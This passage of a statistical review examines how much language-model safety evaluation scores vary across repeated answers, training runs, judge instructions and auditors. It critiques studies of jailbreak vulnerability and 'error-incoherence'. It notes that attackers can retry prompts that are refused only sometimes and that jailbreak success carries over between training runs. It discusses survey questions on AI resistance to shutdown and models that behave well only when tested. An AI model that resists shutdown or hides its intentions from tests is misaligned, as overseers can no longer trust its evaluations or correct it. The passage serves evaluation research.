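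The 92.5% figure is another average of stability rather than a separate finding, because the chance that a randomly chosen answer matches the majority label equals that label's share of the answers. All of the disagreement comes from prompts whose label flips between answers. If those prompts make up a quarter of the test, a single answer to one of them differs from the majority label about 30% of the time.

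Larsen's conclusion that evaluators who use different seeds could contradict each other about the same model is plausible for individual prompts but much less so for the overall harm rate. With partial compliance counted as refusal, the stability index averaged 0.976, so on average 2.4% of a prompt's answers had the less common label. If a prompt gets a harmful answer with probability p, the variance of a single answer's label is p(1 − p), which cannot exceed the share of answers with the less common label. Across repeated runs of all 876 prompts, with one answer each, the harm rate would therefore have a standard deviation of at most about √(0.024/876), or half a percentage point.

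The same figures show that the failures are concentrated in some of the prompts. At least 2.4% of the answers must have complied fully, since the minority share can't be larger than the share of compliant answers. If every prompt had that probability of compliance, more than 38% of prompts would have had a mixture of labels, but only 11.4% did. These models therefore didn't fit the pattern of Model A well.

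An attacker who can repeat a prompt benefits when a model refuses it only some of the time. Larsen found at least one fully compliant answer in 454 of 3,504 prompt-model combinations. Among those 454, the median expected number of tries needed to get such an answer was two. This median excludes combinations where full compliance was too rare to appear in 20 tries.

### Compliance and stability

Within each model, prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable. The rank correlations between the compliance rate and the stability index ranged from −0.47 to −0.70, all with p < 0.001. Larsen takes this as a sign that the models' answers vary more on borderline requests.

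Much, perhaps all, of this correlation follows from the arithmetic behind p(1 − p). With only two labels, the stability index is 1 − p when the compliance rate p is below one half, and p when it is above. If no prompt had a rate above one half, the rank correlation would be exactly −1 for any model. In practice it is weaker because prompts that nearly always get compliance are also stable, and because the partial label can make a prompt unstable even if its compliance rate is zero.

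An invented set of 100 prompts shows how large these effects can be.

| Number of prompts | Refusals | Partial compliance | Full compliance | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.8 |
| 15 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |

The rank correlation between full compliance and stability is −0.53, which is within Larsen's range. If the model always refused the ten prompts in the second row, the correlation would be −0.78. In this example, harmfulness and inconsistency are linked only through the label shares, so correlations of the size Larsen reports are not evidence of any further link. The number of prompts with intermediate probabilities is more informative, because a model could have had the same overall compliance rate with no such prompts.

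### Bias, variance and "incoherence"

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used repeated answers to study whether a model that gets a question wrong fails in the same way each time. They were motivated by a disagreement about the risks of advanced AI. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal could do harm deliberately and competently, while one whose failures follow no pattern is more likely to cause something like an industrial accident.

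They divide the error on each question into two parts. If x is the score of an answer, m is the model's average score and y is the correct score, then x − y = (x − m) + (m − y). Squaring both sides and averaging over answers removes the cross term, because x − m averages zero, and leaves

average squared error = (m − y)² + variance of x.

The first term is the squared bias, the part of the error that repeats from answer to answer. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the sum of the variances over all questions divided by the sum of the errors. This ratio is 0 if the model repeats every mistake exactly, and 1 if all its error comes from variation around a correct average answer to each question.

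For yes-or-no harm scores, the target is 0. A prompt with harm probability p then has an error of p, a squared bias of p² and a variance of p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is 1 − p. For a whole test with mean harm rate μ and overdispersion ρ, the measure from the beta-binomial model, error-incoherence works out as

(1 − μ)(1 − ρ).

The second factor lets the measure distinguish Model A, which scores 0.9, from Model B, which scores 0, even though their variances over single answers are identical. The first factor makes the measure easy to misread, because error-incoherence rises whenever the harm rate falls and ρ stays the same. Suppose a model starts with a 40% probability of harm on every prompt, and two kinds of retraining each reduce its harm rate to 10%.

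| | Before | After: 10% on every prompt | After: 100% on a tenth of prompts, 0% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Variance within prompts | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the second column, error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9 even though the answers become more consistent. The variance falls by more than half, but the bias shrinks even faster. This matters for the paper's results on model size, because Hägele and colleagues write in their accompanying blog post that both bias and variance fall as models grow.

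The main results for multiple-choice questions use a version of error-incoherence based on the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If the model only names an option, the other options have a probability of zero, which the researchers replace with a number close to 10⁻¹² before taking logarithms. With two options and a failure rate of p, the variance is then almost exactly proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the error is proportional to p. Error-incoherence is therefore close to 1 when p is below one half, and close to (1 − p)/p when p is above it. At a failure rate of 20%, this version gives about 1 and the squared-error version gives 0.8. The researchers report qualitatively similar results across versions, but values from different versions are not comparable.

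### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all of which can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs checked by unit tests (SWE-bench), and a set of safety questions. The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance on these tasks comes from both prompt changes and random sampling.

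They grouped the questions by average reasoning length. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning, for every model and task they examined. Accuracy was lower in those groups, though, so the questions were also harder.

Splitting the answers to each GPQA question at that question's median reasoning length holds the question fixed. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although the two halves had similar accuracy. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by the number of actions showed the same pattern.

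By contrast, when the researchers gave models more room to reason by raising the reasoning budget, a setting that developers offer to users, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning does not itself make errors inconsistent. More likely, a model reasons longer and answers less predictably when it has not settled on a solution.

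The results for model size are mixed. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on the easy questions and the same or higher on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose.

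The third comparison came from a survey. Five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a consistent set of goals explains their behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Both rankings reflect people's impressions, since neither group measured any behaviour.

### The safety questions

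The safety questions, from a collection called Model-Written Evals, ask a model about its own inclinations, such as whether it would object to being shut down or accept changes to its training objectives. They do not test whether the model helps with harmful requests, so the scores measure something different from Larsen's.

In the multiple-choice format, the target was the answer labeled in the collection as aligned with safety. Error-incoherence again rose with reasoning length, both on the self-preservation questions in the main text and on the other question sets in the appendix. But the researchers left out sets that showed no noticeable trend, so readers cannot tell from the published results how common the trend is. The researchers also describe some of these results as noisy.

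Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected. The researchers chose this question as an example because it had one of the highest variances in the data. A single answer to it would give almost no information about the model's usual response.

The researchers also removed the answer options and let the models answer freely. Another model converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers computed the average squared distance of these lists from their mean. With a few exceptions, this variance was higher for questions with longer reasoning. It measures spread itself, not a share of the error. But two answers can differ in content and wording while being equally safe, so a higher variance doesn't imply more variation in safety.

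The model-size experiments used MMLU, GPQA and the imitation task, so they give no direct evidence on whether safety scores vary more or less in larger models.

### The dispute over the paper

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) objected, soon after the paper's release in February 2026, that its technical definition of incoherence does not match the word's ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score above 99.9% on incoherence, although its errors are so small that it could pursue a goal very effectively. A broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent.

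In a comment on RobertM's post, one of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". The researchers also revised their blog post to say that the measure describes what the errors look like, not how often they occur.

They did not withdraw the main argument. In their view, RobertM's example describes a relatively safe model, because its rare failures would not amount to pursuing one unintended goal. They make an exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. This reply is reasonable but limited, since they also conceded in the comment that the study did not examine whether errors within a single attempt are consistent with one another. An AI agent that chose a different harmful goal in each run and pursued it competently for hours would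 score high on error-incoherence and still be dangerous.

RobertM also argued that the paper largely ignores models that deliberately hide their intentions. The researchers answered that such a model would show up as bias, since it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true only if the test reveals the behaviour. A model that behaves well whenever it is tested makes no errors there, so there is no error to split into bias and variance.

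RobertM pointed out that error-incoherence fell as Gemma 3 models got larger on four of the five groups of questions, and took this as some evidence against the paper's emphasis. The researchers replied that two of their three settings showed a clear positive relation. However, those two settings, the survey and the imitation task, provide the weakest evidence about how large language models behave. The revised blog post describes the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than the original emphasis.

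Question difficulty is the main problem for the link with reasoning length. Splitting the answers to each question at the median reasoning length removes differences in difficulty between questions, but another critic offered an explanation that the split does not rule out. A short chain of reasoning may plausibly justify only one or two of the options, while a long chain can justify more. Long answers would then vary more because of the structure of the question, not because of any change in the model as it reasons. The data fit both explanations, so they support a prediction that errors on long attempts will be less consistent, but not a claim about the cause.

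*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also objects that the measure pools failures with different causes. A model may lose track of an earlier instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose a harmful action. The post proposes repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision, since this should correct only the first kind. It reports no data, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

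### One checkpoint and other training runs

Statisticians traditionally measure bias and variance by training a model many times, with different seeds or data, and comparing the results. Hägele and colleagues say they instead keep one model fixed and vary only its inputs and the random choice of words in its answers. The variance they measure can be completely different from the traditional one.

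Suppose a developer trains five models with the same method but different training seeds. On one harmful prompt, two of them comply every time and three refuse every time. Each model has zero variance over repeated answers and a stability index of 1, but the compliance rate has a variance of 0.24 across the five training runs, almost the largest possible. An evaluator who tested only one of the compliant models would attribute its failure entirely to bias and might blame the training method, even though the same method produced three models that refuse.

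More answers from the same checkpoint would not reveal the mistake, because they can't show how another training run would behave. They can show which prompts that model fails on only some of the time.

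## Evidence from repeated training runs

To measure how much a training method's results vary, a developer has to repeat the training with only the random seed changed and test every resulting model the same way. In fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, the seed usually fixes the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. In pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, the seed can fix all of the model's initial weights and the order of the text.

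Part of the variance in the resulting harm rates is noise from the tests themselves. An evaluator can estimate this noise by testing one model several times, but many studies do not. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models with three seeds per method and reported the standard deviation over seeds, but ran each benchmark only once per trained model. Their standard deviations therefore include any test noise.

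### Fine-tuning with five seeds

Fraser and colleagues measured both the test noise and the variation between seeds. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, on two general collections of instructions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They fine-tuned each of the four combinations of model and collection with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs (full passes through the data), giving 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. They then gave the models the 440 unsafe requests at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

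Fine-tuning on the original answers raised the harm rate substantially in all four combinations, and further epochs either raised it more or left it there. The increase was much smaller when the Llama model learned from its own answers, so the new content seems to matter more than the fine-tuning procedure.

To check repeatability, Fraser and colleagues tested each base model and one fine-tuned version of it five times at a temperature of 0.7. The gap between the lowest and highest harm rates was generally wider for the fine-tuned models. They conclude that fine-tuning makes models less safe and safety evaluations less consistent.

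That conclusion may be right, but they ran no variance test, and a change in the mean could explain some of the wider range. With one answer to each of 440 prompts, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points at a harm rate of 10% and 2.4 points at 50%. A model whose harm rate rose from 10% to 50% could easily become less repeatable for that reason alone. The comparison also uses repeated tests of one checkpoint, so it does not show that fine-tuning with different seeds produces more variable models.

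The error bands in the study's graphs run from the minimum to the maximum score, and don't show standard deviations or confidence intervals. A range depends only on the two most extreme scores, and it tends to grow with the number of scores. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations with three runs, 2.3 with five and 3.1 with ten. Readers therefore can't compare these bands directly with the standard deviations in other papers, or with ranges from a different number of runs.

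### The extreme case of 0.73 and 0.82

The harm rate differed most between seeds after four epochs of training the Llama model on Dolly, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82. A developer who trained only one model could have reported either figure for the same method.

This gap appears to come from the tests at a temperature of 0.7, where the effects of the seed and random word choice combine. At a harm rate near 0.78, sampling noise has a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, so the 9-point gap is about 4.5 times that limit. With noise at that limit, five normally distributed scores would have a range this large about 1% of the time. But Fraser and colleagues picked out the most extreme case, and they tested 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at this temperature. If the noise were at its limit in all of them, the chance of at least one such range would be roughly one in five.

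The real noise was probably well below the limit, because the limit assumes that every prompt has the same harm probability. The harm rates also varied between seeds at a temperature of 0, which removes random word choice. The seed therefore almost certainly affected the harm rates, but 9 points is a poor estimate of its usual effect.

Fraser and colleagues also compared the two temperatures and found that the Llama models had a higher average harm rate at 0.7 in every configuration, while the Mistral models showed no clear difference. Because the bands for the Llama models overlap considerably, they warn that a study with only one fine-tuned model might have reached a different conclusion. The overlap does not establish this, since they tested the same checkpoints at both temperatures. If every checkpoint's harm rate rose by two points, the bands would still overlap, but every seed would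 show the same increase. Pairing each checkpoint's two scores would show whether the choice of seed could reverse the result.

### Toxicity of the answers

A harm rate records only whether the model fulfilled a request. For the hate-speech prompts, Fraser and colleagues also measured how toxic the answers were, using Perspective API, a Google content moderation tool that gives each text a score from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that a reader would find it toxic. They took one model of each type fine-tuned on Dolly, repeated the test five times at each epoch, and scored only the answers that the judge had not labelled as refusals.

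The mean, maximum and variance of Mistral's toxicity scores all rose after fine-tuning. The mean was still only around 0.3, but some answers were highly toxic. Llama's mean score changed much less, even though the model fulfilled more requests as training continued. The two models' harm rates rose together, but the severity of their harmful answers changed differently.

The Mistral result is one of the clearest reports of a change in the spread of graded safety scores, but it has at least three possible explanations:

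- Fine-tuning may have made some answers to the same prompts much more toxic.
- The fine-tuned model answered prompts that the base model had refused, and those prompts may invite more toxic answers.
- The scores had more room to vary once their mean had moved away from zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest possible variance is 0.09 at a mean of 0.1 and 0.21 at a mean of 0.3.

The maximum also tends to rise because there are more answers to score. An evaluator could separate the first two explanations by comparing only the prompts that both models answered. Fraser and colleagues did not report this comparison or a variance test. The five repetitions used one fine-tuned model, so this result also does not measure variation across seeds.

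One of their examples shows why a second score is still useful. When a user asked for insults to use against a relative, the judge counted both models' answers as fulfilling the request, although the Llama model had written a harmless remark about the economy (toxicity 0.04) and the Mistral model had listed crude insults (0.90). Toxicity scores can also be wrong. In another case, a Llama model refused to attack Asian students and rebuked the user, but its reply scored 0.55.

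The pattern was different in a smaller experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Five versions fine-tuned on Alpaca had a lower average harm rate than the base model, with large differences between seeds. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards during or after fine-tuning. Yet the fine-tuned versions sometimes produced threats and sexual insults that the researchers did not see from the base model, so some of the remaining failures were worse even though the average had improved.

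### Data, pretraining and post-training

Varying only the fine-tuning seed captures just part of the variation in training, because all the runs start from the same pretrained model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) included variation from pretraining as well. They used 25 data recipes, each a pretraining dataset with its own sources and filtering. For every recipe, an earlier project had released three one-billion-parameter models, pretrained with different seeds. Chang and colleagues gave each of these 75 base models the same safety training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

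Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. These prompts wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers measured a model's vulnerability to each prompt as its rate of non-refusal, then averaged this over the prompts. They divided the variance of these averages among three sources. Differences between models with the same base model show the effect of the post-training seed. Differences between base models from the same recipe, beyond what post-training would cause, show the effect of the pretraining run. The recipe accounts for the remaining variance.

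| Source of variation | Share of the variance in mean vulnerability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

About half of the variance came from differences between runs of the same recipe. The intervals are wide, and the data do not establish that the recipe matters more than the pretraining run.

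The paper also reports figures that show the absolute size of these differences. On the judge's original scale, a single model's mean vulnerability typically lies 3.44 percentage points from the long-run average for its recipe. The shares of variance on that scale are almost the same as in the table, so this error corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. The recipe averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Chang and colleagues also compared pairs of recipes using one model from each. In 23.4% of cases, the order was the reverse of the one obtained from all six models per recipe.

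If a developer repeats only the post-training of one base model, the error can fall from 3.4 points towards 2.7, but no lower. Training three base models with one post-training seed each reduces it to 2.0 points. Pretraining is far more expensive, so most developers can repeat only post-training, which contributes less of the variance.

The judge adds some uncertainty because it often mistook refusals for compliance. Its labels gave a mean vulnerability of 0.528, which the researchers reduced to 0.278 after checking a sample by hand. Their correction used the average error on each of two groups of prompts, so it cannot remove errors that differ between models.

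Chang and colleagues did not test whether some recipes produce more variable models than others. Their analysis gives a single estimate, across all 25 recipes, of the share of variation in scores that comes from pretraining runs. With three base models per recipe, comparing any two recipes would detect only a very large difference in spread.

### Different failures with the same variance

Two runs can have the same average vulnerability and the same variance across prompts but fail on different prompts. Chang and colleagues measured this by correlating two models' vulnerabilities across all the jailbreak prompts.

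Sampling noise lowers such a correlation, because even identical models would get slightly different rates from 20 answers per prompt. The researchers corrected for this by dividing by the square root of the product of the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation between its rates on one run of the test and the rates it would get on a repeat. In one set of twelve models, the reliabilities were about 0.945, so an observed correlation of 0.930 became 0.930/0.945 = 0.984.

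| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| The same data recipe, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

A new pretraining run changed which prompts a model failed on much more than a new post-training seed did, and using different data as well made only a little more difference. This order was the same for all 25 recipes. The recipe strongly affects how often a model fails but has little effect on which prompts it fails on.

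A variance test would miss this completely. If two models' scores have the same standard deviation σ across prompts and a correlation of r, the differences between their scores have a variance of

2σ²(1 − r).

Suppose σ is 30 percentage points. The prompt-by-prompt differences would then have a standard deviation of about 5 points for two models from one pretraining run (r = 0.984) and 18 points for two models from different runs of the same recipe (r = 0.811). In both cases each model's scores have a variance of 900, so only a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows how much the two models differ, as in the earlier example with four prompts.

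Among 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. A developer who found and fixed the worst template on one model could easily miss the worst one on the next. The most effective prompts carried over well as a group, however. Chang and colleagues found that the top tenth of prompts on one model succeeded only about 7% less often, in relative terms, on another run of the same recipe. The paper's title is therefore accurate about individual prompts, but an attacker with a large collection of jailbreaks would lose little when switching between runs.

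### Whether the seed itself matters

A seed does not completely determine a training run, although researchers often describe these differences as effects of the seed. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow as training continues. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed. After safety training, models from any two of these three runs had a mean correlation of 0.844, only slightly above the figure for different seeds and far below 0.984.

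Other models shared either the initial weights or the order of the data with an earlier run, but not both. Sharing either one made no detectable difference to the correlation. Variance "over seeds" is therefore better understood as variance over training runs, and fixing the seed does not remove it. The evidence comes from reruns of only one base model, so the exact figure of 0.844 may not apply to others.

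Errors by the judge could have exaggerated the similarity between models from the same run, because those models often write nearly identical answers and the judge may make the same mistake on both. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. Under their labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294) for models from the same pretraining run than for models from different runs. Under the judge's labels, the difference was 0.203. These correlations are lower and noisier than those in the table because they use three answers per prompt. The researchers' labels confirm that the difference exists, but its size remains quite uncertain.

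The result also held for models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and for one recipe with different safety data. But all of the models are very small by current standards and had the same general type of safety training. Larger models with stronger safeguards might differ less between runs because they refuse nearly everything, or their few remaining failures might be even more specific to one run.

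### What three seeds can show

Researchers who train larger models often use three runs per method. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other, so that the defender learns to resist increasingly varied attacks. They compared this method, DACE, with an earlier one, MAGIC, and report three runs of each for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

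One of the tests, XSTest, measures whether a model still answers harmless requests that look dangerous. The models from the three MAGIC runs answered 94.5%, 93.6% and 94.4% of these requests, and those from the three DACE runs answered 94.0%, 94.4% and 94.0%. The means are almost equal, at 94.2% and 94.1%, so a difference in means cannot explain the difference in spread. The standard deviation is 0.49 percentage points for MAGIC and 0.23 for DACE, but three runs of each are too few to conclude that DACE gives more predictable results.

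The variance ratio is about 4.5. With three scores in each group, the two-sided p-value of the F test is 2/(1 + F), where F is the larger variance divided by the smaller. This gives p = 0.36, even if the scores are normally distributed, as the test assumes. The Brown–Forsythe test gives p = 0.59. The F test would reach significance only if the variance ratio were at least 39, with one standard deviation more than six times the other. The 95% interval for the true ratio of standard deviations runs from 0.34 to 13, so MAGIC could be much less or much more variable than DACE.

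Yu and colleagues used the standard deviations to judge which differences in the means were larger than the variation between runs, and they treated the difference on XSTest as noise. They did not claim a difference in spread. Comparing means with three seeds is reasonable when the means are far apart, as they were on several of the harmful-request tests.

| Test | Mean, MAGIC and DACE | Standard deviation, MAGIC and DACE | Variance ratio | p, F test |
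|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 94.2% and 94.1% | 0.49 and 0.23 | 4.5 | 0.36 |
| WildJailBreak, successful attacks | 19.7% and 6.9% | 1.55 and 0.70 | 4.9 | 0.34 |
| DAN, successful attacks | 4.5% and 0.5% | 0.39 and 0.18 | 4.7 | 0.35 |
| HarmBench, successful attacks | 5.4% and 2.5% | 0.74 and 0.13 | 32 | 0.06 |

DACE had the smaller standard deviation on ten of the eleven safety measures, a pattern more suggestive than any single row. On the eleventh, both standard deviations were zero to three decimal places. But the measures are not independent, because they all come from the same six training runs, and one unusual MAGIC run could have widened the spread on many tests at once. DACE's scores were also closer to the floor or ceiling on most tests, which tends to reduce variance. DACE had the larger standard deviation on three of the six measures of general ability.

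The three MAGIC runs also may not be repetitions of one procedure, because one is the published run by MAGIC's developers and Yu and colleagues trained the other two. They found that one of their runs differed from the published results by only 0.34 points on average, so the procedures were evidently close, but that gap is not negligible compared with a standard deviation of 0.49.

DACE may well produce more consistent models than MAGIC. The XSTest result is worth following up because the means are so similar, but the follow-up would need closer to the 18 runs per method calculated earlier for a twofold difference.

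### Outlying runs

A normal distribution may describe training runs poorly, because a run occasionally goes wrong in a way that the others do not. *PolyPythias*, a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues, examines the stability of fifty pretraining runs and the outliers among them. Chang and colleagues point out that it tested base models, which had not been trained to refuse requests. The study is therefore a reason to expect some outlying runs, but it does not show that such a run would also be unusually harmful after safety training.

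Small studies will usually miss rare outliers. If one run in 25 were an outlier, a set of three runs would contain no outliers 88% of the time, and a set of ten would contain none 66% of the time. A developer would need 74 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. When a small study does include an outlier, that run can account for nearly all of the variance, as in the earlier example where one bad run out of five made an F test significant. The developer should then publish the result of every run as well as the standard deviation, so that readers can tell whether the method varies in general or failed once.

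## Evidence from changing the judge or the wording

A model's safety score depends partly on the judge and the instructions the judge receives. Researchers measure the spread these create by holding the tested model or its saved answers fixed and changing only the measuring procedure. If the answers are fixed, a change in the harm rate cannot come from sampling noise in prompt rates or from variance due to training seeds.

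### Twelve instructions for one judge

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the same answers under 12 instructions, all of which defined harm as specific information that someone could act on. Six instructions told the judge to assess each claim separately, and six asked for a single overall verdict. In each group of six, three described the judge as a safety expert and three did not, which gave four types of instruction with three wordings each.

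| Tested model | Lowest harm rate | Highest harm rate | Standard deviation over the 12 instructions | Largest range among three wordings of one type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% | 8.8 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8% | 21.9% | 6.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% | 4.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 0.7 | 2.1 |

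The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates averages 13.4 points, and the last column averages 10.8. Rewording alone can therefore move a harm rate almost as far as changing the type of instruction as well. Variances, unlike ranges, can be split into parts that add up, and about 79% of the variance in DeepSeek V3's 12 rates lies between wordings of the same type. If N instructions were sorted into k equal groups at random, the expected share within groups would be (N − k)/(N − 1), which is 8/11, or 73%, here. The four types therefore explain no more of this variance than random groups would be expected to.

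The third wording of each type gave the highest rates for five of the six models. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may be a reason. But the third wording was also the strictest among the instructions without a persona, so the persona cannot be the whole explanation.

Most of the instability came from requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Their harm rate varied by 39.6 points across the instructions, while no other category varied by more than 5.4. The average rate over all six models varied by 12 points. Copyright requests make up a quarter of the test, so they account for roughly 10 of those points. The rates for cybercrime and for chemical and biological weapons varied by only about 4 points.

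The choice of instruction also changed the spread between models. The six harm rates had a mean of 5.7% and a standard deviation of 4.5 points under the most lenient instruction, and a mean of 17.6% and a standard deviation of 13.3 points under the strictest. The variance was almost nine times as large, although the answers were identical. The standard deviation divided by the mean hardly changed (0.80 and 0.76), so the stricter instruction roughly multiplied the rates by a common factor. This did not hold for every model. MiniMax M2 had higher rates when the judge assessed claims separately, while the other models tended to have lower ones.

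Zhang had no human labels, so he could not determine which instruction was most accurate. A second experiment used three judges but gave each one different instructions. GLM-5, which received all the third wordings, had an average harm rate of 14.2%, well above the other two judges. This does not show that GLM-5 is a strict judge, because Claude Sonnet averaged 17.0% with the same wordings.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* separates the effects of judge and wording more clearly. Three judges graded 141 fixed answers from four models under several wordings. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the estimated mean score, wording alone for less than 0.5%, and wordings that affected some judges differently from others for a further 12.4%. Zhang's main experiment used a single judge, so it could not distinguish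 this last kind of effect from a general effect of wording, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. The difference in test questions may also matter, because much of Zhang's result depends on copyright.

### Fifteen wordings for a safety classifier

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, studied seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, acting as safety filters. Each model labeled inputs as safe or unsafe. The score was the probability that the model gave to "unsafe", so it could change even when the label did not.

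The researchers wrote 15 instructions in three families of five. One family allowed only the label, another allowed a short explanation after it, and the third allowed an explanation in a set format. On two test collections, the standard deviation of an input's 15 scores averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and collection. The largest possible value on this scale is 0.5.

Differences between instructions in the same family accounted for 87% of this variance. Grouping the instructions at random would give 12/14, or 86%, so grouping them by permitted output format explained no more of the variance than chance. As in Zhang's study, an evaluator who tried one instruction from each family would learn little about how much scores could vary within a family.

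Inputs with more variable scores were misclassified more often. For one model, the average error rate rose from 15% in the least variable tenth of inputs to 51% in the most variable tenth. Part of this link follows from the limits of the scale, because a standard deviation of 0.4 is possible only if the average score lies between 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is far from certain. Setting aside the inputs with the most uncertain average scores usually reduced the error rate more than setting aside those with the highest standard deviations.

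### Changing the auditor as well as the judge

In longer tests, another model often plays the user and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour over several turns. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) call this model the auditor in *When No Benchmark Exists*. They studied whether developers can compare models in a language or field with no labelled safety test, using eight Norwegian scenarios as an example.

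The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its normal version and in an "abliterated" version, modified to remove the tendency to refuse. Four sizes of the normal model served as auditors and judges, always at least as large as the tested model. The judge graded each conversation from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted the average to a score from 0 to 100, where higher means safer. They ran each combination ten times. Changing the judge did not affect the conversations, but changing the auditor did, because it changed what the tested model had to answer.

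The researchers report the influence of each factor as a partial η² (eta squared), which is the variation due to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. These values can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of a total. Within one analysis, the unexplained variation is the same for every factor, so η²/(1 − η²) can be used to compare the factors' relative sizes. The last two rows of the table use this conversion.

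| | All models | Normal models only | Abliterated models only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial η², tested model | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Partial η², auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Partial η², judge | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Auditor's variation as a share of the tested model's | 37% | 45% | 19% |
| Judge's variation as a share of the tested model's | 30% | 37% | 20% |

The tested model had the largest effect in all three analyses, which supports the researchers' claim that the scores mainly reflect the model. This result was easier to get in the first column, which includes models with their refusals deliberately removed. Among normal models, which are closer to what a buyer would compare, the auditor and judge together produced about 80% as much variation as the tested model. All three η² values are higher for normal models, but mainly because less variation is left unexplained.

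The choice of auditor can also compress the scores. With GPT-5 as the auditor, the normal models scored near the bottom of the scale, with almost no differences between them. A developer who switched to a stronger auditor between two tests could mistake this compression for a real fall in spread.

Gautam and colleagues recommend ten runs because, for normal models, the average of nine runs was typically only 0.9 points from the average of all ten. That gap follows from the arithmetic, because a single run was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, and leaving one out always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a ten-run average is about 3.5 points.

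### How judge error changes a variance ratio

Suppose the judge's score X is the true score T plus an error E. Then

Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E) + 2 Cov(T, E).

If the error is independent of the true score, the covariance is zero and the error adds its variance to each group's true variance. Two models with true variances of 4 and 1, and an error variance of 3 for both, will have observed variances of 7 and 4, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.75. Independent error with the same variance in both models pulls the ratio towards 1 but never past it, so it can hide a difference but cannot create one or reverse its direction.

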